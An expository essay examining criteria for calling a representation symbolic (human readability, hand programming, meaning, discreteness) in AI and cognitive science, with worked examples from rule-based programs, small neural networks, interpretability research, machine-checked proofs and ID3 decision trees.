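# What Makes a Representation Symbolic: Readability, Hand Programming, Meaning and Discreteness

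## Symbols, symbol systems and neural networks

In artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science, a symbol is an element that a system can store, copy, compare and combine with others into larger structures, as a mathematician combines letters and signs into formulas. Researchers disagree about what to add to this minimal description. Logical calculi, grammars and programs that reason from stored rules are the standard examples of symbolic systems. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as discrete units combined in structured ways, and traces the approach back to Pāṇini's theory of language, from around 500 BCE, and Aristotle's logic, from around 350 BCE.

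Neural networks, which power today's strongest AI systems, look nothing like this. A network encodes a sentence as a vector, which is a list of numbers. McCoy and colleagues show one sentence both as a tree with words at the ends of its branches and as a block of about fifty decimal numbers. Are the numbers symbols, or do they contain symbols in a form that a human reader cannot see? Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, call the networks behind chatbots "purely connectionist models" ("connectionist" is the older word for work with neural networks), and soon after report that symbolic representations have emerged inside them. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about how engineers build the models and the second is about what develops in them during training, but that depends on what "symbolic" means.

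The answer also matters to psychology. The way people combine ideas and learn quickly has been some of the strongest evidence that human minds work with symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks now show similar abilities, which weakens this evidence. Their argument holds only if the networks do not themselves work with symbols, and Griffiths and colleagues accept that some might.

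### The physical symbol system

The best-known definition comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, two founders of AI, who presented it in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) says that a physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns such as ink marks or electrical charges in a memory chip. An expression consists of several symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. The system also contains processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions.

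An expression *designates* an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, an address in a computer's memory designates the data stored there, because a program that holds the address can fetch or change that data. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. In this sense, which is narrower than the everyday one, a computer interprets a stored program by running it, whether or not anyone would call that understanding.

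Newell and Simon then add five requirements, which are easy to overlook:

- A symbol may designate any expression whatsoever; nothing fixes its use in advance.
- For every process of which the machine is capable, there are expressions that designate it.
- The machine has processes for creating any expression and for changing any expression in arbitrary ways.
- Expressions persist until a process changes or deletes them.
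- The number of expressions that the system can hold is essentially unbounded.

Together, the five requirements come close to describing a general-purpose computer, as Newell and Simon intended. They note an especially close similarity to Lisp, a programming language from 1959–60 whose programs and data are both nested lists. Being a physical symbol system is a stronger property than containing symbols. A program that only applied one fixed rule to a short list of facts would manipulate symbols in the ordinary sense, but it would fail most of the five requirements.

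According to Newell and Simon, the idea of a symbol system took decades to develop. Formal logic had treated proof as a game with meaningless tokens. Alan Turing's theoretical machines of the 1930s worked on strings of zeroes and ones, and the stored-program computers of the 1940s could treat their own programs as data. Symbols that designate something first appeared in 1956 with list processing, in which lists hold the addresses of other lists. Colleagues would ask Newell and Simon which list finally held the data, and found it strange to hear that there were only symbols designating further symbol structures.

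Newell and Simon used this definition in their physical symbol system hypothesis, the claim that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false, and supported it with computer models of human thinking, two decades of problem-solving programs, and the lack of an equally specific rival. Neural networks have since become that rival. A capable network counts against the "necessary" half of the hypothesis only if analysis finds no symbol system inside it, which depends on what one accepts as a symbol.

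The definition also does not settle what "symbol" means elsewhere. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell pointed out that his notion of a symbol is internal to the theory. He called it a hypothesis that this notion also covers the symbols people use every day.

### A rule and a network at work

As a small example of symbolic computation, suppose a program has stored the fact `(human socrates)` and the rule `(if (human ?x) (mortal ?x))`. The question mark shows that `?x` is a variable, which any name can replace.

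1. The program compares the first element of the fact, `human`, with the first element of the rule's condition. The two match.
2. It moves on to the second element, finds the variable `?x` in the rule and `socrates` in the fact, and records that `?x` stands for `socrates`.
3. It copies the rule's conclusion, `(mortal ?x)`, and writes `socrates` where the variable stood.
4. It adds the new expression, `(mortal socrates)`, to its store of facts.

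Once the blank is filled, the inference is modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude "B" from "if A then B" and "A". None of the four steps requires knowledge of people or death. If a programmer replaced `human` with `gleeb` throughout, the program would run exactly as before. The form and arrangement of the elements determine what the program does.

The example also shows the difference between tokens and types. A token is one physical occurrence of a symbol, and its type is the kind that all its occurrences share. The rule and the fact each contain a token of `human`, in different places in memory, and step 1 succeeds because the program treats the two as the same type. When it has finished, the fact and the new conclusion each contain a token of `socrates`. (Engineers who work on language models use "token" in another sense, for a chunk of text. A common procedure, as Keller and Eisenmann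 explain, cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and gives each chunk an identifying number: 359, 71 and 66291. Each entry in such a vocabulary is a type, and each appearance of the chunk in a text is a token in the older sense.)

A neural network, by contrast, consists of units joined by links, each of which has a number called its weight. According to Griffiths and colleagues, a unit's activation depends on the weighted sum of the activations that feed into it. For example, a network with two input units, two hidden units (those between input and output) and two output units might receive the input vector (1.0, 0.5).

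- The first hidden unit has incoming weights 0.8 and 0.4. Its sum is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0.
- The second has weights −0.6 and 0.2. Its sum is −0.5, and because hidden units in this network turn negative sums into zero, it passes on 0.
- The first output unit has weights 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5.
- The second output unit has weights −0.3 and 0.7, which gives −0.3.

The output vector is (0.5, −0.3). Suppose (1.0, 0.5) is a code for "Socrates is human" and (0.5, −0.3) is a code for "Socrates is mortal". Then the network has used multiplication and addition to reach the same conclusion as the program. None of its eight weights is a copy of the rule, and no step moved a name from one expression to another. Changing the input to (0.9, 0.5) shifts the output slightly, to about (0.46, −0.28), whereas misspelling `human` in the stored fact stops the program at step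 1. In real networks, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the training examples.

The vector (1.0, 0.5) need not have one number for Socrates and another for being human. In a distributed representation, each item is spread over many units and each unit helps encode many items. The opposite is a local code, which has a separate unit for every item. McCoy and colleagues give a small example of a distributed representation. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), a network might encode "dogs jump" as their sum, (2.6, 1.5), where both words contribute to both numbers. The vectors in the seven language models they analysed are between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers long.

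Such encodings led the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky to propose in 1988 that networks operate below the level of symbols, on what he called subsymbols. A subsymbol is the activity of a single unit, and many subsymbols together do the work of one traditional symbol. In *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* (2000), the philosopher István Berkeley asked what a subsymbol looks like in practice. He described a network with 14 input, 10 hidden and 3 output units, which he and his colleagues had trained to classify 576 simple logical inferences by type, such as modus ponens, and by validity.

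They recorded the activation of every hidden unit for every inference. One unit's activations fell into three distinct bands of 192 inferences each, with averages of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82. The first band contained all the inferences with "or", the second those with "if … then", and the third those with "not both … and". Most units were harder to label, but all valid cases of modus ponens produced the same pattern of bands across the ten hidden units. The properties behind this pattern were those in the textbook rule, except for one check that the restricted set of problems made unnecessary.

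Berkeley found two definitions of a symbol in the literature of 1993 that give opposite answers to whether this network is symbolic, even if everyone accepts the same measurements. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon called patterns symbols when they can designate or denote, and a level of activation that stands for "or" meets that condition. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau also required combinatorial power, which a single level of activation lacks.

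### How to test a definition

Two terms from logic make such disputes easier to handle. A property is necessary for being symbolic if every symbolic system has it, and sufficient if everything that has it is symbolic. A single counterexample refutes either claim, though each claim needs a different kind. Suppose someone defines symbolic systems as electronic ones. A student who works through a proof with pencil and paper does symbolic computation without electronics, so being electronic is not necessary. An old radio is electronic but is not a symbol system, so being electronic is not sufficient either.

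A criterion may pass one half of the test and fail the other. Several properties may each be necessary and only jointly sufficient. And a property that fails both halves can still be good evidence, in the way that grey hair is evidence of age. (Newell and Simon's "necessary and sufficient" concerns a different relation, the one between symbol systems and intelligence. It takes a definition of "symbol" for granted.)

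The method works only if the parties agree on some cases beforehand. Two examples will serve for symbolic programs. One is a theorem prover, which derives new formulas from given ones by rules of inference, as the Socrates program does on a tiny scale. The other is a Lisp program that takes lists apart and builds new ones.

A mercury thermometer, by contrast, is nonsymbolic. Its column rises and falls with the temperature, and no process copies or rearranges parts of it. The slide rule is a more instructive example because it computes. To multiply 2 by 3, the user places two lengths end to end, one proportional to the logarithm of 2 (0.301) and the other to the logarithm of 3 (0.477). The total, 0.778, is the logarithm of 6. The lengths represent numbers, but the device works by adding magnitudes, not by taking expressions apart or building new ones.

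All four cases are open to some dispute. Thermometers and slide rules carry printed numerals, which almost anyone would count as symbols, so the clear case has to be the column or the sliding lengths, not the whole object. Harnad argues in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that a system is not symbolic just because an observer can interpret it as following a rule, so a thermometer does not become symbolic when someone describes it as following the rule "if it gets warmer, rise". Harnad also asks how symbols could have a meaning that does not come from the people who read them. Someone who holds that a real symbol must mean something to the system that uses it may refuse to count the theorem prover as a clear case. The test provides no argument against this view, but the view has a drawback, since it excludes from the class of symbolic systems the programs for which computer scientists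 introduced the word.

The same machine can be symbolic under one description and not under another. For example, a Lisp program can simulate a neural network, and a digital computer stores the network's numbers as bits. To separate such descriptions, Griffiths and colleagues use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level), the representations and procedures it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry them out (the implementation level). Anyone who calls a system symbolic should say which representations they mean, since vectors may not be symbolic even if the bits that encode them are.

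### The criteria in use

People commonly use four tests of whether a representation is symbolic, often without stating them. A representation is symbolic under the human readability test if people can read and understand it. It is symbolic under the hand programming test if a person, rather than a learning algorithm, put its elements and rules into the system. The semantic content test requires its elements to mean or stand for something. The discreteness test requires them to come from a set of separate elements, with nothing in between that counts as a further element. A fifth candidate is combinatorial structure, the capacity of elements to form larger structures in which their arrangement matters. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based their 1988 case against neural networks as models of the mind on combinatorial structure.

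Papers from the summer and autumn of 2026 use different criteria for what makes a representation symbolic. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) combines several, describing symbolic representations as discrete, based on a vocabulary defined in advance, and understandable to people by construction. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) defines a symbol as "a discrete, scale-invariant categorical identity" and finds symbols in populations of neurons in monkeys' brains. Nobody programmed these symbols, and people can't simply read them off. Keller and Eisenmann define symbols as internal representations that stand for concepts, objects, events or relationships.

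Researchers have long disagreed about what a symbol is. In *What the &lt;0.70, 1.17, 0.99, 1.07&gt; is a Symbol?*, published in *Minds and Machines*, Berkeley (2008) surveyed the disagreement and found little consensus between philosophy, psychology, computer science and cognitive science, or even within each of them. He proposed conventions of terminology and some constraints rather than defending one correct concept. He also sorted the issues that divide people, including how symbols relate to tokens, what designation is, and how simple symbols differ from complex ones. His survey does not settle which of the competing requirements a system has to meet.

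The tests have been easy to confuse partly because the classic programs pass all of them. In the Socrates program, the words are readable, a person typed them in, they stand for something (at least to that person), each is sharply distinct from the others, and they combine into facts and rules. When all the candidates were programs like that, it made little difference which property a researcher named. To find out which properties matter, we need cases that have some of them but not others.

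## Human readability: whether people must be able to read a symbol

Popular reference works often explain "symbolic" AI as "human-readable", and surveys of the field use similar terms. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies that use symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks, describes symbols as "discrete, human-interpretable entities that represent knowledge". One of its examples of early symbolic AI is MYCIN, a medical program that could show its users which rules had led to a diagnosis. *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (Ferrone and Zanzotto, 2017) lists two important features of symbolic representations: basic symbols combine into larger structures in which they remain recognisable, and the representations are interpretable "in the sense that we can read them".

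Readability is an appealing test because the rule file of an expert system contains words, while the file of a large neural network contains billions of numbers.

### What "readable" can mean

People call a representation readable for at least three reasons: its names are familiar words, as in `bird(tweety)`; a person can follow the whole computation and see why it ends as it does; or a person can decode the content with some effort, as a cryptographer recovers a message. A long tax law has familiar words, but few people can follow all of it. A five-line proof in an unfamiliar notation is easy to follow once someone has explained the rules, even if its letters stand for nothing.

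Ferrone and Zanzotto make a similar distinction for vectors. They call a vector human-interpretable if each of its numbers has a specific meaning, and decodable if it can be turned back into a readable, symbolic representation, however obscure it looks. One of their examples encodes a word by its number of vowels, consonants and non-alphabetic characters, so that "mouse" becomes (3, 2, 0). Every number has a meaning, but the opening and closing brackets both become (0, 0, 1), so no decoder can tell them apart. Another of their codes counts how often each word occurs in a sentence. It gives "a cat catches a mouse" and "a mouse catches a cat" the same vector, so a reader can tell which animals are involved but not which one catches the other.

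A code can also become harder to read without losing information. Suppose the code for "cat" is (1, 0) and the code for "mouse" is (0, 1). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Neither coordinate now stands for a single animal, but anyone who knows the angle can rotate the vectors back and recover the words exactly.

Ferrone and Zanzotto treat interpretability as a matter of degree and use it, reasonably, to measure how far a vector is from a symbolic representation. But defining "symbolic" as "decodable" would be circular, because decoding a vector, in their sense, means turning it into a symbolic representation. To apply the definition, we would already have to know which representations are symbolic.

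### Replacing the names

The Socrates program in the previous section ran as before after a programmer changed `human` to `gleeb`. A programmer can also replace every name. Suppose a program has the rule "bird(x) implies flies(x)" and the fact "bird(tweety)". A second copy replaces `bird` with `G1`, `flies` with `G2` and `tweety` with `c`.

| What the program does | With English names | With arbitrary names |
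|---|---|---|
| Fetches the rule | bird(x) implies flies(x) | G1(x) implies G2(x) |
| Fetches the fact | bird(tweety) | G1(c) |
| Compares the fact with the rule's condition | bird matches bird, so x stands for tweety | G1 matches G1, so x stands for c |
| Fills in the conclusion | flies(tweety) | G2(c) |

The two derivations correspond step by step, and the same is true of longer derivations. Let *r* be a renaming that gives each name a new name and never gives two names the same one. If a conclusion *C* follows from premises *P* by rules like the one above, then *r*(*C*) follows from *r*(*P*) in the same number of steps, because the program only checks whether two tokens belong to the same type, and *r* doesn't change which tokens match.

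Careless renaming can still break the program. If the programmer changes a name in the rule but not in the fact, the rule no longer applies to the fact, just as if the name were misspelled. If `bird` and `flies` both become `G1`, the rule turns into "G1(x) implies G1(x)" and can produce only facts the program already contains. The program therefore depends on which names are the same and which are different, but not on whether anyone recognises them.

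The Socrates program is the Tweety program with `bird` renamed to `human`, `flies` to `mortal` and `tweety` to `socrates`. Someone who saw only `G1`, `G2` and `c` could not tell whether the program was about birds or humans. They also could not notice that the rule is false of penguins, which is obvious when the names are `bird` and `flies`.

Programmers often replace familiar names with arbitrary ones. Before publishing a web page, many developers run a tool that shortens the variable names in its code to single letters, and the page works as before. Lisp has a built-in function, `gensym`, that produces new arbitrary names. Theorem provers also create names. Given "everyone has a mother", a typical prover introduces a function with a name like `sk1`, where `sk1(x)` is the mother of x. The prover may use such a symbol in thousands of steps, and the symbol may disappear before anyone sees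 it. If symbols needed familiar names, theorem provers, which are clear examples of symbolic systems, would be working partly with something other than symbols.

### Wishful mnemonics and Lisp tokens

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) attacked "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. In a passage that Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", and so assumes what the research was supposed to show. As a test, he advises the researcher to rename the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. A name that describes the mechanism, such as "NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER", would also be honest.

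McDermott also criticized the name of the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes his complaint that the name had caused "needless excitement and distraction". He suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

People who work on neural networks choose wishful names just as easily. Mitchell gives the example of benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) with names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation". By 2021 the best systems had scored higher than humans on several of them, and headlines announced that computers now read better than people. According to Mitchell, the tests covered only narrow versions of the abilities in their names.

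In *Truly Part Of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) discussed another of McDermott's examples. A 1970s program might represent the idea that happiness is a state of mind as `IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)`. Yudkowsky wrote that the `HAPPINESS` node has nothing inside it and is just "a naked LISP token with a suggestive English name". McDermott suggested renaming `STATE-OF-MIND` to `G1073`, after which the expression "looks much more dubious". Yudkowsky replaced all the names, which gave `G1071(G1072, G1073)`, and argued that the English names "don't grow back" once deleted. The expression might be about happiness, but it might also be about hamburgers or apples.

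Yudkowsky was mainly interested in what it takes to know something. A program that can add can work out "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen" again after someone deletes it, but a program that only stores this fact cannot. McDermott mostly worried about researchers fooling themselves. Neither was trying to define symbols, and what gives a name its meaning is a separate question. But the renaming test works only if renaming the tokens leaves us with the same program. If an unreadable token were no longer a symbol, the test would turn a symbolic program into a nonsymbolic one, and we could learn nothing about the original from the result. McDermott and Yudkowsky both treat `G1073` as a token like any other.

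Even a stranger to the program can see that `G1` occurs in both the rule and the fact, so a defender of the readability test could give up familiar names and appeal to this visible structure. That works for short expressions on paper, but signs can be symbols even when nobody can read them. The signs of Linear B, which the Mycenaean Greeks used for their accounts, were already symbols before Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952, although nobody alive could read them. In the 1940s, the American scholar Alice Kober had nevertheless found groups of words with the same beginnings and different endings, and concluded that the language was inflected.

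If a representation only has to be decodable in principle, Linear B always passed the readability test, but the test excludes very little. The rotated vectors for "cat" and "mouse" also pass, and few people who use readability as a criterion would want to call those symbolic.

### Are logical models easier to read than neural networks?

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, used the same idea to challenge the belief that models based on logic, probability or causality are interpretable and neural networks are not. His example was a causal diagram that seems completely transparent, of the kind familiar from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work. In it, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

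Wentworth attributes this to the labels. The mathematics would be the same if the five boxes had random strings for names, but anyone interpreting the diagram would then have to work out which thing in the world each box corresponds to, just as researchers must when they study a unit in a neural network.

One of several readers who objected to the post argued that people had created the boxes to represent rain and sprinklers, and could specify how each box connects to the system's inputs, whereas nobody assigns such roles to the units in a neural network. Wentworth replied that variables in large hand-written programs also stop matching their names, and that many common bugs are of this kind. For example, a variable called `total_price` may no longer include tax after someone has edited a different file. He admitted that the problem is much worse in automatically generated systems than in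 hand-written ones of the same size. The reader answered that in that case deep learning *is* less interpretable. Wentworth responded that a fair comparison must be between systems that can solve the same problems. He argued that a logical model as capable as a modern neural network would be far too big to write by hand, so a learning process would have to generate it too.

Another commenter named large symbolic models that people work with successfully, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. No single person can understand all of such a system, but the commenter considered these systems far more interpretable than learned networks. Others agreed with Wentworth about the labels but thought his title went too far, since a difference in degree may still be large.

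The objections are fairly convincing against the title, but they do not support the readability test, because they attribute the difference to who built the models and how big they are. A logical model that a machine learned from data, with a million unlabelled variables, would be about as hard to read as Wentworth says, and nobody in the discussion suggested that it would stop being a logical model.

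### Proofs that nobody can read through

A computation can also be too long to follow. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). A person who spent five seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would take about eight years to read it.

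A shorter version, with 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November, and the same reader would get through it in two weeks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with his own computer checks, as he reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The shorter version is much easier to read, but it is no more symbolic. The checker handles both versions the same way, by comparing expressions and applying rules to them according to their form.

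An older example has much simpler steps and is far longer. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether we can colour each whole number from 1 to *n* red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek translated this into a problem for a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true.

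Each number *k* gets a variable *x<sub>k</sub>*, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Every triple adds two conditions to the formula. For 3, 4 and 5 they are:

- *x*<sub>3</sub> or *x*<sub>4</sub> or *x*<sub>5</sub> (at least one of the numbers is red)
- not *x*<sub>3</sub> or not *x*<sub>4</sub> or not *x*<sub>5</sub> (at least one is blue)

Heule and his colleagues found a colouring that works up to 7,824 and proved that none works up to 7,825. Their proof takes up about 200 terabytes. A person reading one 3,000-character page a minute without stopping would need more than 120,000 years to read it. A checking program verified it instead.

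A person could check any single step of these proofs, but the same is true of neural networks, which work by multiplying and adding numbers. The small network in the previous section needed eight multiplications, which anyone could check with a pencil, and a large language model does vastly more arithmetic of the same kind. So if being able to follow each step is enough to make something readable, neural networks are readable too. Requiring that a person be able to follow the whole would rule out the 200-terabyte proof.

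Stan and colleagues, who put "human-interpretable" into their description of symbols, also warn that symbolic form does not guarantee interpretability. It also depends on the size of the rules, on how they are named and grouped, and on which of several equivalent forms one chooses. The choice of form can make a large difference. Suppose an office accepts an application if at least one of ten pairs of documents is complete. As a list of alternatives ("both documents of pair 1, or both of pair 2, …"), the rule has ten items. We can also write it as a list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition lists one document from every pair and is met if the application includes at least one of those ten. There are 2<sup>10</sup> ways to choose the ten documents, so this version has 1,024 conditions. The two versions accept exactly the same applications and use the same twenty document names,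 but only the first is short enough for a clerk to apply from memory.

### Readable things that are not symbolic

Whether or not readability is necessary for a representation to be symbolic, it is not sufficient. A bar chart of monthly rainfall may show at a glance that April was twice as wet as March. The names of the months and the numerals on the axis are symbols, but the bars represent rainfall by their height, much as a slide rule represents logarithms by length. The bars are easy to read because height is a magnitude we can compare by eye. If someone erased all the writing, we would still see that one bar is twice as high as another.

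The mercury thermometer is one of the clear nonsymbolic cases. Without a scale, the column shows only that it is warmer or colder than before. Once a glassmaker engraves a scale next to it, anyone can read off 21 degrees. The scale adds readability without changing how the mercury expands and contracts, just as renaming `bird` removed readability without changing the derivation.

In machine learning, Stan and colleagues count linear models, along with decision trees and rule-based systems, among the models that are understandable by design. A linear model might estimate the price of a flat as 40,000 plus 3,000 for every square metre, which makes 280,000 for a flat of 80 square metres. Few models are easier to read. Yet it computes a weighted sum, as the units of a neural network do. If readability were sufficient, a single unit with well-named inputs would be symbolic, and it would stop being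 symbolic when an engineer connected it to a million others.

Labelled features from language models are a harder case, because people disagree about whether anything inside these models is symbolic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to express the activations of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet as combinations of a few features drawn from millions. To find out what a feature represented, they looked at the inputs that activated it most strongly. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When they fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

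The experiment shows that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is more than wishful thinking, since researchers can use it to predict what happens when they change the feature. It does not show that the feature is a symbol. A feature of this sort contributes an amount that researchers can increase or decrease. The network may or may not also store the feature in different places and combine it with others in ways that depend on their arrangement, and the label could be equally accurate either way. Following McDermott's advice and calling the feature "G0034" would help researchers investigate this.

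### Symbols as interfaces

Even if all of this is true, readability may still be the purpose of symbols. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, defends a view of this kind with the example of a traffic light. Human drivers cannot calculate the paths of all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a junction. The light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green, which drivers can reason about. If all the cars drove themselves and continuously exchanged information, they might no longer need the light. But a pedestrian who wants to cross cannot inspect what the cars have computed, and a city council cannot write laws about the vectors they compute with.

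Sun thinks AI in general is developing in this direction, and sums up the view in the slogan "Symbols are interfaces". Early programs reasoned with symbols because computers could handle only a highly simplified model of the world. Today's networks can do without much of this explicit reasoning. But people's memory and attention have hardly changed, so we still need specifications, explanations and laws in symbolic form.

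In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Tom Mitchell (2023) reached a related view from research on the brain. They define a symbol as a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept. On their account, symbols are primarily tools for communication between people or other agents, but we also use them privately to describe and guide our own thoughts, and they help us learn. They hold that thinking consists of patterns of neural activity, and that symbols are "not the foundation of our thinking".

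Silver and Mitchell draw part of their evidence from experiments in which people read single words while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields. About 100 to 150 milliseconds after a word appeared, researchers could tell from the recordings how many letters it had, but this information was gone by 300 milliseconds. Information about the word's meaning, such as whether it referred to something graspable, emerged gradually, was largely complete after 400 milliseconds and lasted longer. Other studies found almost the same brain activity for the English word "house" and the Portuguese word "casa". Silver and Mitchell conclude that most reasoning presumably works with the brain's representations of concepts, not its representations of words.

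The evidence supports a difference between words and concepts, but the timing of the brain's response to single words can't settle the more contentious question of whether the brain's codes for concepts are symbols. Silver and Mitchell reserve the word "symbol" for external signs, so by their definition the brain's code for the concept of a house is not a symbol. People who believe that the mind works with symbols usually count such codes as symbols, because the mind can store them and combine them into larger structures.

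Someone who views symbols as interfaces can also accept most of what critics of the readability test argue, because saying what something is for does not define it. A key, for example, is still a key when it no longer fits any lock. Sun adds that his slogan is not meant literally, and that intelligent systems will go on using symbolic representations wherever these have computational advantages. Such symbols need no human reader. He also holds that the specifications and explanations people ask for need not mirror what happens inside the machine. A network's clear explanation of its decision therefore does not prove that it reached the decision by manipulating symbols.

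Still, symbols are stable and repeatable, which helps explain why they are so often readable. To make the program with `G1`, `G2` and `c` readable again, a person needs a dictionary with three entries. Those entries are enough even if the program grows to a million lines, as long as it introduces no new names, because every token of `G1` belongs to the same type. Nobody can write such a dictionary for the individual units of a distributed representation, because each unit helps encode many different items. Readable names are therefore decent evidence that a system has stable, repeatable elements, at least if the names belong to the parts that the system computes with.

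## Hand programming: whether a person must put the symbols in

People typed in the rules of an expert system and the names those rules use, which is why the names are usually readable. Neural networks, by contrast, acquire their weights by training. In the 1970s and 1980s this difference was so obvious that "symbolic" and "hand-coded" became near synonyms. Few researchers have proposed hand programming as a formal definition of "symbolic", but people rely on it whenever they assume that something a system has learned cannot be symbolic.

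*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the builders of the medical program MYCIN, describes how people entered knowledge into MYCIN and their earlier chemistry program, DENDRAL. In the first version of DENDRAL, a function called `WEIGHT` contained the atomic weights of a few common elements, and a programmer had to edit it whenever a new element came up. MYCIN kept its medical knowledge apart from the rest of the code, so a user could add a rule in simplified English. In an example from 1974, the user enters a rule that if an organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood, and probably entered through the digestive tract, then it is probably a bacteroides, with a certainty of 9 out of 10. MYCIN translated the rule into Lisp, split "gram-negative rod" into a stain and a shape, and printed the result for the user to approve.

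*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) reports that interviews with experts typically produced a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. People called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Quinlan's remedy was to have a machine find the rules in examples.

"Putting the symbols in" can mean choosing the vocabulary, such as "stain" and "bacteroides", writing the rules that use it, or building a general capacity to store, match and combine symbols. People did all three for MYCIN, which got the general capacity from Lisp and from the program that applied its rules. People don't always have to do all three. *Knowledge Engineering* notes that a program that learns from hospital records may be able to skip the stage in which experts and engineers work out the concepts, if the terminology in the records is good enough. Such a program would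 take its vocabulary from people and find the rules itself.

### Growing a decision tree

Quinlan's program ID3 does this with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. His small example is a table of 14 Saturday mornings, nine suitable for some unspecified activity and five unsuitable. It lists each morning's outlook, temperature and humidity, and whether it was windy.

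ID3 first measures how uncertain the verdict is before any question. For *p* suitable and *n* unsuitable mornings, the uncertainty in bits is

*I*(*p*, *n*) = −(*p*/(*p*+*n*)) log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/(*p*+*n*)) − (*n*/(*p*+*n*)) log<sub>2</sub>(*n*/(*p*+*n*)).

This is 0 if all the mornings have the same verdict and 1 if they are evenly split. For nine and five it is 0.940. ID3 then works out how much uncertainty would remain after each possible question. For the outlook, the numbers are:

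| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The average, weighted by the number of mornings in each row, is 0.694, so asking about the outlook removes 0.246 bits of uncertainty. Humidity would remove 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029. ID3 therefore puts the outlook at the top of the tree and repeats the procedure for each row. The overcast mornings need no further question. Humidity is enough to classify the five sunny mornings, since the three with high humidity are unsuitable and the two with normal humidity are suitable. Wind is enough to classify the rainy ones.

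The finished tree classifies all 14 mornings correctly without using temperature. A person chose the four attributes and their possible values, but nobody wrote the rule "if it is sunny and the humidity is high, the morning is unsuitable". ID3 also worked with up to 30,000 examples and 50 attributes.

Suppose a weather expert had studied the same table and typed in the same tree. The two files would be identical, and a computer would process them in the same way. If hand programming were necessary, only the expert's file would be symbolic, even though nobody could tell the two apart by inspecting them.

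A defender could accept this consequence, since some properties do depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, is still a forgery. But researchers call systems symbolic partly to explain what they can do, such as handle new cases correctly. Two identical copies of a file perform the same whatever their origins, so their origins cannot explain any difference in performance.

### Learned programs with variables

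Inductive logic programming learns richer symbolic structures than decision trees, which have no variables and might be dismissed as compact tables. Its rules are written in the notation of logic. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains that such a system receives background knowledge, positive examples and usually negative ones. It then searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

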